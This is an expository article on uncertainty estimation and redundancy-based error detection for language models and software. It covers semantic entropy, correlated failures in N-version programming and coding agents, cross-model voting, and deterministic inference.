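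On GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, the vote raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Wang and colleagues reasoned that different ways of thinking about a problem lead to its "unique correct answer", while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. They noted that the method works only for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Extending it to open-ended text would require a good measure of whether two texts agree.

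They also found that the model's answer was correct more often when more of its samples agreed with the winning answer, and proposed using low agreement as a sign of low confidence. This made the vote a way to detect errors by comparing outputs.

### Grouping answers by meaning

"Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer in different words, so an exact comparison reports a mismatch. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore grouped samples by meaning before measuring how much they varied. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A second language model makes this judgement. Adding up the probabilities of the answers in each group *c* gives *p*(*c*), and the *semantic entropy* is

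SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*).

It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing. If they fall evenly into *k* groups, it is log *k*. (Logarithms here are natural.)

Suppose a model generates twelve answers that all mean people with type 1 diabetes lack insulin, each worded differently. If each wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be log 12, or 2.48. Grouping the answers by meaning reduces it to zero, as a user would want. If another model's answers are split equally among insulin, cortisol and dopamine, its semantic entropy is log 3, or 1.10, a high value that is a useful warning.

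If a model is asked to name one part of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs, then heat, fuel and oxygen are all right answers. A model that gives each of them a third of the time also has a semantic entropy of 1.10, although it is never wrong. Grouping by meaning keeps the three answers separate because none of them entails another. Grouping heat with fuel while keeping insulin and cortisol apart would require knowing which answers are right. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the result as "conflating diversity with uncertainty". A user who discards answers with high entropy will therefore reject some correct ones.

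Semantic entropy can also miss errors, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer has low entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, intended it to detect only what they call *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but the ranges overlapped so much that a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one in only about 58 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most uncertainty quantification methods measure how consistent a model's answers are with one another and have no access to the facts.

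### What the spread of answers can prove

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, worked out when the spread of a model's answers must indicate error. They compare two distributions over the possible answers, after grouping by meaning. The model's own distribution is *p*. The reference distribution, *p*\*, gives the proportions in which the right answers should appear. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two,

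KL(*p*\*‖*p*) = Σ *p*\*(*y*) log [*p*\*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)].

This is zero if the distributions are identical and large when the model gives little probability to an answer that is common in the reference distribution.

If only one answer, *y*\*, is right, the formula reduces to −log *p*(*y*\*). High entropy then guarantees a large error, because a model that spreads its probability widely gives little to any single answer, including the right one. If the entropy is at least δ, no answer can have a probability above some limit α, so the error is at least −log α. With three possible answers and an entropy of 0.95, α is about 0.6 and the error is at least 0.51.

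Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, since the model may have put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer. But confident mistakes add a lot to a model's average error, so a model with a small average error cannot make many of them. Let γ be the smallest probability that the top answer can have when the entropy is at most δ (which must not exceed log 2). Let *L* be the model's average error over all questions and *q* the share of questions with entropy this low. Tomov and colleagues proved that, among those questions, the share with an error of at most −log γ is at least

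1 − *L* / [−log(1 − γ) × *q*].

For example, an entropy below 0.325 means the top answer has a probability of at least 90 percent. If this holds for 80 percent of the questions and the average error is 0.2, the top answer is right on at least 89 percent of them.

Both guarantees disappear when a question may have several right answers. A model with any distribution *p* over *K* answers has zero error if the reference distribution equals *p*, but an error of at least log *K* if only its least likely answer is right. Its samples come from *p* in both cases, so no score calculated from *p* alone, such as semantic entropy or the share of samples that give the most common answer, can distinguish ignorance from legitimate variety.

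A model that splits its answers evenly between heat, fuel and oxygen has an error of zero if the reference distribution weights all three equally, and 1.10 if only one is right. Low entropy is just as hard to interpret. A model that gives three answers with probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent may match the reference distribution, or it may have an error of 3.9 because the answer it gives least often is the only right one.

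The proof assumes the user has no other information about the question. If a user knew that all *K* answers were equally right, an even spread would be a sign of a good model and a narrow one a sign of error. But users seldom know how many answers are right.

### A test against Wikipedia

Tomov and colleagues tested this on real models, using questions with several right answers from two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA. To get a reference distribution for each question, they counted the English Wikipedia passages that supported each right answer. For the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives Elsa 67 percent and Anna 33. The resulting sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. They then sampled each model thirty times per question and calculated the *concordance*, the probability that, of two questions,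 the one with the higher entropy also has the larger error (0.5 for guessing).

For Google's Gemma 3-12B, semantic entropy had a concordance of 0.91 on TriviaQA, whose questions each have one reference answer. Concordance fell to 0.55 on MAQA\* and 0.66 on AmbigQA\*. It may be higher on AmbigQA\* than on MAQA\* because many AmbigQA\* questions have one dominant answer. On the questions with the most even reference distributions, high entropy tended to go with smaller errors, although it is usually read as a sign of larger ones.

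| Gemma 3 model | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

As the models get larger, entropy predicts errors better on TriviaQA but worse on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues explain that small models often don't know the answer and produce arbitrary ones, so a wide spread accompanies error. Larger models, they say, have learned more of the right answers and spread their samples over them. If this holds beyond the Gemma family, entropy will become less reliable on questions with several right answers as models improve.

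By contrast, versions of the models further trained to follow instructions gave the same answer to most questions nearly every time, even when several answers were right. This left almost no variation to measure.

These scores measure how well entropy predicts a model's distance from Wikipedia's proportions, not how well it predicts whether an answer is valid. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, but its error by the divergence measure is about 0.87, as large as that of a model that finds the only right answer to a question 42 percent of the time. (This calculation follows Tomov and colleagues in assigning a probability of 1 percent to "Anna", which the model never gives.) They repeated the test with reference distributions from two other large text collections and got similar concordances, so the choice of Wikipedia matters little. Those tests also measured distance from proportions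 rather than validity.

### The same questions with one or several right answers

Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, did test validity. They also addressed another weakness of comparing TriviaQA with MAQA\*, which is that the two sets cover different subjects. They built 539 triplets of matched questions, which OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted and people checked and corrected. In each triplet, one question has a single right answer. A second question on the same subject accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third lacks a detail needed to answer it, as in asking when "that building" went up.

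Five models answered the questions, and GPT-5 marked an answer as right if it was on the list of valid answers. Goloburda and colleagues then applied 16 methods of estimating uncertainty and scored each by how well it ranked the answers. To compute the score, they discarded answers, starting with the most uncertain, and measured the accuracy of those that remained. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.

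Averaged over the five models, all 16 methods did worse when several answers were right. Semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429. For *stated confidence*, where the model gives a probability that its own answer is correct, the score fell from 0.611 to 0.262. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Semantic entropy, one right answer | Semantic entropy, several | Stated confidence, one right answer | Stated confidence, several |
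|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.427 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.338 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.572 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.764 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.855 | 0.295 |
| Average | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.611 | 0.262 |

For the small Llama model and for Qwen, semantic entropy worked about equally well on questions with one right answer and questions with several. For the large Llama model, its score was more than two thirds lower on questions with several. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and so repeats it, while a large model has learned several and alternates between them. This fits the pattern in the Gemma models. The figures for the strongest models are less certain because they rest on few errors. GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 single-answer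 questions wrong, and 44 of those with several right answers.

Harder questions cannot explain the whole drop. Gemma 3 12B's entropy scores fell even though it answered 77 percent of the questions with several right answers correctly, compared with 69 percent of the single-answer questions. Methods that use the probability of a single answer are flawed because that probability falls when a model spreads its probability over several valid answers. If the model divides it evenly among *N* valid answers, each has probability 1/*N*, and a score of −log *p* rises from zero to log *N* without any loss of accuracy. Right answers to these questions then get scores like those of wrong answers to other questions.

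The questions with a missing detail caused the opposite problem. The models asked for clarification at most 3.5 percent of the time. They usually chose one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence, so the uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

Goloburda and colleagues also ran the five methods that need only a model's text on the newer reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. All five did worse on both models when several answers were right. The simplest method, which counts the distinct meanings among the samples, had its score on GPT-5.6 fall from 0.340 to −0.029, slightly worse than discarding answers at random.

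### Predicting which questions are ambiguous

Since no score calculated from the answers alone can solve the problem, one remedy is to use information about the question. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a small classifier on labelled examples to estimate the probability *a* that a question is ambiguous. They also trained two programs to predict errors from uncertainty scores, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones, and combined their predictions:

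predicted error = (1 − *a*) × *E*(clear) + *a* × *E*(ambiguous).

In another version of the method, they trained a single error predictor and adjusted its result in proportion to *a*.

One example is the question of how many levels Pac-Man has. Some people say 256, the total, and others say 21, the level after which the game stops getting harder. An error predictor that used only semantic entropy estimated a 73.8 percent chance that the model's answer was wrong. Adjusting for ambiguity lowered that estimate to almost zero.

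For Qwen3-14B's answers, the ranking score for semantic entropy rose from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.761 on TriviaQA, where Staliūnaitė and colleagues also found underspecified questions. When the error predictor already had all six uncertainty measures they studied, the score rose much less, from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA and from 0.787 to 0.813 on TriviaQA.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from recognising ambiguity. The classifier is only moderately accurate. It ranks an ambiguous question above a clear one about 73 percent of the time on AmbigQA and 62 percent on TriviaQA. Yet its estimates often helped more than the true labels, which raised the semantic entropy score only to 0.471 on AmbigQA and 0.673 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think a probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The classifier may also have detected other signs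 that an answer is wrong. This would explain why, for one of the weaker measures, its estimates raised the TriviaQA score from 0.204 to 0.569 while the true labels made almost no difference. The reported gains may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose their programs' settings using the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used for the final scores.

### Adding disagreement between models

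Another remedy is to compare a model's answers with those of other models. *CoE* (2026) points out that semantic entropy cannot reveal a disagreement between models that are each sure of a different answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement as the difference between the average similarity among a model's own answers and their average similarity to answers from a group of models. It adds this difference to the variation within the model's own answers to get a total uncertainty.

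The comparison used ten answers in each case, either two from each of five models or all ten from one model. On average over the five models, total uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than a single model's own variation did on all ten tasks. The measure was the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one. It was 0.15 higher with total uncertainty on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and 0.13 higher on translation from German. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

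Most of this benefit comes from catching a model that confidently repeats a wrong answer, since other models are likely to answer differently. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models was most informative on questions with one right answer that the models phrase alike, and they warn that it may fail on questions with several distinct right answers. Total uncertainty improved the results on AmbigQA, but that dataset mixes ambiguous and clear questions, and the overall figure does not separate them.

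Tomov and colleagues proved that disagreement between models has the same limitation as the spread of one model's answers. Suppose one model always answers "heat", another always "fuel" and another always "oxygen". *Mutual information*, a standard measure of disagreement within a group of models, is then at its maximum, although every answer is right and the group gives the three in equal proportion. In their experiments with three real models, mutual information had a concordance of 0.85 on TriviaQA, 0.58 on AmbigQA\* and 0.51 on MAQA\*, where it was hardly better than guessing.

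## When redundant versions make the same mistake

Output comparison can also fail in the opposite case, when versions agree on a wrong answer, as the two planners that lacked the same rule did. How often this happens depends on whether separately written programs fail independently. If they do, two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs will fail together only once in a million.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

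Knight and Leveson designed their missile-launch experiment to test this assumption. The 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 yes-or-no results differed from the reference program's.

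Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

To see what independence would predict, let *p*ᵢ be the failure rate of program *i*. The probability that no program fails on a given test is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ... (1 − *p*₂₇).

If *P*₀ is the probability that no version fails on a test and *P*₁ is the probability that exactly one does, then two or more fail with probability 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. If the versions failed independently at the observed rates, this would happen on about 126 tests in a million, a tenth of the actual number. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

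About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. One was in a check for whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can measure the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at one end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. The fault made one program fail on 231 tests and another fail on 37 of those same tests. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. The student with the most experience of real-time programming also made several of the same mistakes as other students.

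### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, objected, as did several of his former students at UCLA. They blamed a "casual programming process" and too little testing, and argued that teams working under stricter rules would rarely share faults. In their own study, six teams wrote flight control software in six languages. Among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

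Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for its six programs. Its specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for the missile task, and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later rejected the hypothesis that 20 programs written by a method similar to UCLA's failed independently.

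Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised another objection that matters more for error detection. He pointed out that a vote produces a wrong result only if the failing versions return similar wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that returns no result has failed too. Who is right depends on what the system does after a mismatch. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red whenever two programs disagreed, so two different wrong outputs would only have stopped the trains. That response would not work for an aircraft in flight, which cannot stop. The 1,255 tests include failures with different wrong outputs, so that number is an upper limit on the errors a comparison would have missed.

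Later experiments partly supported the critics. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes one that followed a stricter version of the UCLA rules. After acceptance testing, 11 of its 12 programs had no known faults. Careful development reduces shared faults, but it also leaves fewer errors for redundancy to catch. With the NASA programs, a vote of three still failed, on average, a quarter as often as a single program.

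### Why separate programmers fail together

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee published a theoretical explanation of why programmers can make the same mistakes without influencing each other. Some inputs are harder than others for every programmer.

Suppose programs receive only two inputs, equally often. Of all the programs that people might write, 1 percent would fail on the easy input and 19 percent on the hard one, so a randomly chosen program fails 10 percent of the time. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on the easy input with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent, and on the hard input with probability 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.61 percent. On average, they fail together 1.81 percent of the time, nearly twice the 1 percent (0.10 × 0.10) expected if their failures were independent.

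In general, let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on the input *x*. Then

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var the variance. The programs fail independently overall only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

Littlewood and Miller refined the theory in 1989 by allowing different development methods to find different inputs hard. If one method has failure rates of 1 and 19 percent on the two inputs and another has 19 and 1 percent, a program from each will fail together only 0.19 percent of the time, less often than if their failures were independent. Bishop reports a real case in two programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system. One had a fault that could only turn a 0 into a 1, and the other had a fault in a similar function that could only turn a 1 into a 0, so the two never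 failed together.

The structure of a task can also make unrelated faults show up on the same inputs. If a result is "yes" when any of several conditions holds, a program that wrongly finds one condition true still gives the right result whenever another condition is true. Its error is visible only when the correct result is "no". If that is the case for 10 percent of inputs, and two programs each make such an error independently 1 percent of the time, each visibly fails on 0.1 percent of inputs. They fail together on 0.001 percent, which is ten times the product of their failure rates. The missile task has many results of this kind, and Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case for this effect.

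### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They had 23 language models, run in five agent systems, each write a program in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 screening tests. When these were run on a million random inputs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

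Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains them, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

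The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents. In each language, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs. There were only 429 such inputs in all, so the 419 must have been nearly the same in each language.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a group as failing when at least two of its members failed. The mean number of failures per million fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs. Part of the improvement in the mean comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Leaving that program out would have lowered the mean for single programs to 173.

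| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Such tests if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |
| Mean failures per million, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Mean failures per million, vote of three | about 40 | 131 |
| The same vote if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

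The agents wrote more reliable programs than the students, but voting removed only 66 percent of the agents' failures, compared with about 94 percent of the students'. In both experiments, voting improved reliability far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently.

Voting can work on this task only because the specification fixes all 241 output bits. Apart from borderline cases, such as the angle measured in two directions, all correct programs return the same output, so their votes count toward the same answer. Correct rover planners may return different plans and split their votes.

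### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

The missile task is a single problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming contest problems, after excluding six that allowed several valid outputs. Twelve models, not including the largest of the time, wrote solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt. As in the older experiments, only programs that passed a few basic tests were counted in the votes.

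A single program passed every test for its problem 88 percent of the time. Voting among three programs raised this to 90 percent, and voting among five raised it to 91. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have gained if the same programs had failed independently. The actual gain was 0.43 of that amount with three programs and 0.44 with five. With five, independent failures would have brought the success rate to roughly 95 percent, so voting gained about three points out of a possible seven.

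Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. The researchers examined 34 partly correct programs for a problem that asked whether values on a grid were connected. The programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. On other problems, the failures were identical. Many programs repeated a calculation step by step where a direct formula existed, and all of them ran out of time on the same large inputs.

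### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Models that answer questions directly also share errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer among four. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if their errors were random.

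A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent, but the average model scored 74.6 percent, and the vote beat 11 of the 15. Voting would have been a good choice for someone who did not know which model was best, so Manrique and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it does not help.

They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know nearly all the answers. The figure cannot support that, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

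Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong option when both erred. For code, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. They measured whether programs failed the same tests, not whether the wrong outputs matched.

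Repeated samples from a single model share errors too. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a model gives each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent draws with those frequencies. The simulation reproduced almost all of the agreement seen when the majority was wrong for five models with downloadable weights, and between 59 and 93 percent of it for models in the GPT-4.1 family. Much as Eckhardt and Lee described, the samples need not influence each other to agree on a wrong answer, because the question makes the same mistake likely in each of them.

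### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement between models works best when a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had four models from different developers each solve a problem once and took the most common answer. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, this was right 70 percent of the time. A vote over 32 samples from one of the four models was right 43 percent of the time.

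Some of that difference could come from the other three models being better at mathematics, so Liu also compared groups of equal size and average accuracy. On the same competition, groups of different models still beat repeated samples of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points. These figures are rough because the competition had only 30 problems, but the vote across models also did better on a set of 674 olympiad problems.

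Unanimous answers are much more reliable on some benchmarks than on others. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, all four models agreed on 85 percent of the problems, and their shared answer was right 99.5 percent of the time. Unanimous answers were right only 77 percent of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70 percent of the time on MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question.

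Liu explains the difference with a simple model. Suppose that a model that gets a question wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability *s*. For *M* models,

P(all agree on the tempting wrong answer) = *s*^*M* × P(all are wrong).

If all four models are wrong on 20 percent of questions and *s* is 0.6, they will all give the same wrong answer on 2.6 percent of questions. If *s* is 0.1, this falls to 0.002 percent. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so there are many possible wrong answers, and Liu found no case in which all four models gave the same one. On GPQA, they did so on 3 percent of the questions. In some of those cases, every model had applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

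### What diversity of model, language and prompt buys

Using different models helps more than changing the programming language or the prompt. For each factor (model, language and prompt), Nogueira and colleagues compared votes among three programs that shared it with votes among programs that differed in it. The table shows the share of the possible gain that each vote achieved.

| | Same | Different |
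|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Some pairs of models did better, and the best reached 0.59. But no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS, the strongest single model, which solved 98 percent of its problems.

The effect was similarly modest for the missile programs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65 percent of pairs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 percent of pairs from different systems. The shares were 63 percent for pairs written in the same language and 55 percent for pairs in different languages.

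Liu measured the correlation between errors, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they are identical. It was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Most of the reduction therefore came from using a different model, and choosing one from another family reduced the correlation only a little further.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may barely reduce shared errors. They studied pairs of models judging whether statements are true. If the models wrongly accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept the same false statement with probability

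*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

The models' own error rates often matter more than the correlation between their errors. If two models each accept 20 percent of false statements and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they will both accept the same 9.8 percent of false statements. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15 percent of false statements, it falls to 6.8 percent.

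## Making different valid answers comparable

Correct programs for the missile task nearly always return the same output, and engineers can try to recreate that condition on other tasks. They can remove the choices that lead correct versions to different answers, or compare something those choices do not affect. If either approach works, a mismatch again means at least one version is wrong.

### Making every version choose the same way

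For the rover, the specification could add a tie-break that requires planners to return the valid plan that comes first in alphabetical order. This shrinks the valid set from {ABC, ACB, BAC} to {ABC}, so two sound planners must return the same plan.

They are sure to match only if each planner searches the whole valid set, and many planners stop early. Suppose each planner finds two of the three valid plans, with every pair equally likely, and returns the one that comes first alphabetically. It returns ABC two thirds of the time and ACB one third of the time. Two sound planners match with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, so they still disagree on four missions in nine. A planner can easily search all six orders of three rocks, but twelve rocks have 479,001,600 orders.

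Adding a tie-break rule to the search takes less work. If two rocks are equally near, every planner could choose the one that comes first alphabetically, and both of the nearest-rock planners would return ABC. This doesn't help when planners use different heuristics, and rounding can turn an exact tie into a small difference, so planners may still choose different rocks.

The choice of tie-break also affects which errors a comparison can catch. A planner that lacks the rule about A and C, and searches all six orders, will also return ABC, so its fault does no harm on this mission. If the tie-break is reverse alphabetical order, sound planners return BAC and the faulty one returns CBA, so a comparison will catch the error. But two planners that both lack the rule will always match, because both return CBA, whereas with different heuristics they might have returned different plans.

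Versions can also agree on intermediate decisions. In the earlier example, three versions computed the length of the rover's drive as 121, 120 and 120 metres and ended up with three different plans. If they exchange these lengths and all use the median, they will all plan one trip, and they can settle the battery charge in the same way. But every version must then calculate the length at the same point in its work, which rules out designs that never calculate it. If two of the three lengths are wrong in the same direction, all three versions will use a wrong value and return matching plans.

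The most extreme way to remove choices is to run the same program twice. Powell and colleagues describe a prototype laptop for aircraft mechanics that runs one Java program on two operating systems and compares everything the copies try to display or send to the aircraft. If the outputs differ, the laptop stops both copies and warns the mechanic. This can catch malicious software that has corrupted one operating system, but a fault in the Java program would produce the same wrong output on both.

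### Repeating a language model's output exactly

A language model often gives different answers to the same request even when it is set to always choose the most likely next word, which should make every answer the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a Qwen model with this setting answered the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical up to the physicist's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are right, since Queens is part of New York City.

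The cause is rounding. A server handles several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds long lists of numbers. Rounding makes the totals differ slightly when the order changes, which can change which of two almost equally likely words comes first. Thinking Machines Lab replaced the routines that do this addition with *batch-invariant* ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new routines, compared with 26 seconds before.

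Developers soon built the method into SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. According to *LLM-42* (2026), however, a single request for repeatable output forces the whole batch through the slower routines, which cut the server's throughput by 56 percent in one test. *CoRun* (2026) offers a faster approach that keeps most of the fast routines. Most fast routines give the same result wherever a request sits in a batch, as long as the batch has the same shape, so the system uses scheduling and padding to control the shape. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results must also supply the routines with the same inputs each time.

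Repeatable output helps engineers find faults in the server, but it cannot reveal the model's mistakes. If the model gets the distance between two bicycle stops wrong, it will give the same wrong distance on every run. Repeatability also removes the variation that self-consistency relies on. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that this variation is valuable and opposes deterministic inference for that reason.

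### Checking a model's output by running it again

A customer who pays a company to run a particular model may want to know whether the company ran it or substituted a cheaper, compressed copy. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check this that tolerates small rounding differences.

The model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible token *i* a number ℓ(*i*), which is higher for likelier tokens. The software adds random noise *g*(*i*), multiplied by a setting *T* called the temperature, and chooses the token with the highest total:

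score(*i*) = ℓ(*i*) + *T* × *g*(*i*).

A starting number called a *seed* determines all the noise. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they should nearly always choose the same token. The checker runs the provider's finished text through a trusted copy of the model and, at each position, subtracts the score of the provider's token from the highest score, which gives zero if the choices match. If the checker's scores are 9.31 for "Queens" and 9.30 for "New", and the provider chose "New", the difference is 0.01, which rounding could explain.

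At each position, the checker starts from the words the provider has written so far rather than from text of its own, so one harmless difference cannot make everything after it differ too. The checker then averages the differences over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set using trusted machines.

More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, but more than 95 percent often matched in slightly faulty runs too, so the method needs many tokens to tell them apart. It detected models compressed to 4 bits per number almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A looser check measures only how likely the text is under the model. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its average likelihood matched the original's, this check did little better than guessing. Exact matching is stricter because a shared seed leaves very few acceptable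 tokens at each step, while many different texts can have the right average.

The threshold has to allow for differences between honest machines. For one of the three models, the standard method could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the provider and the checker used the same equipment, but not when the trusted set included two types of graphics processor. One honest setup differed from the others about as much as a fault the method was meant to catch, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. They write that users must decide which differences are acceptable.

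The method needs the model's weights and the provider's sampling procedure, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. It also checks only whether the provider ran the right computation. If the genuine model gives the wrong birthplace for Feynman, the trusted copy will reproduce the mistake.

### Converting answers to a standard form

Engineers can convert different outputs into a common form before comparing them, instead of forcing versions to produce the same output. The outputs "0.5" and "1/2" then match. So do two lists of an equation's solutions in different orders, if the comparison sorts both lists first.

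*BASE* (Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov, 2001) applied this idea to whole computer systems. Its library runs several copies, or replicas, of a service such as a file server. They all process the same requests and must return the same results. The replicas can use existing products from different manufacturers, so developers don't have to write several versions from scratch.

Existing file servers return different results even when they work correctly. Each server gives a file an identifier, called a handle, which client programs use to request the file again. The NFS standard lets servers choose handles arbitrarily. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter common specification that assigns identifiers by a fixed procedure and requires directory listings to be in alphabetical order.

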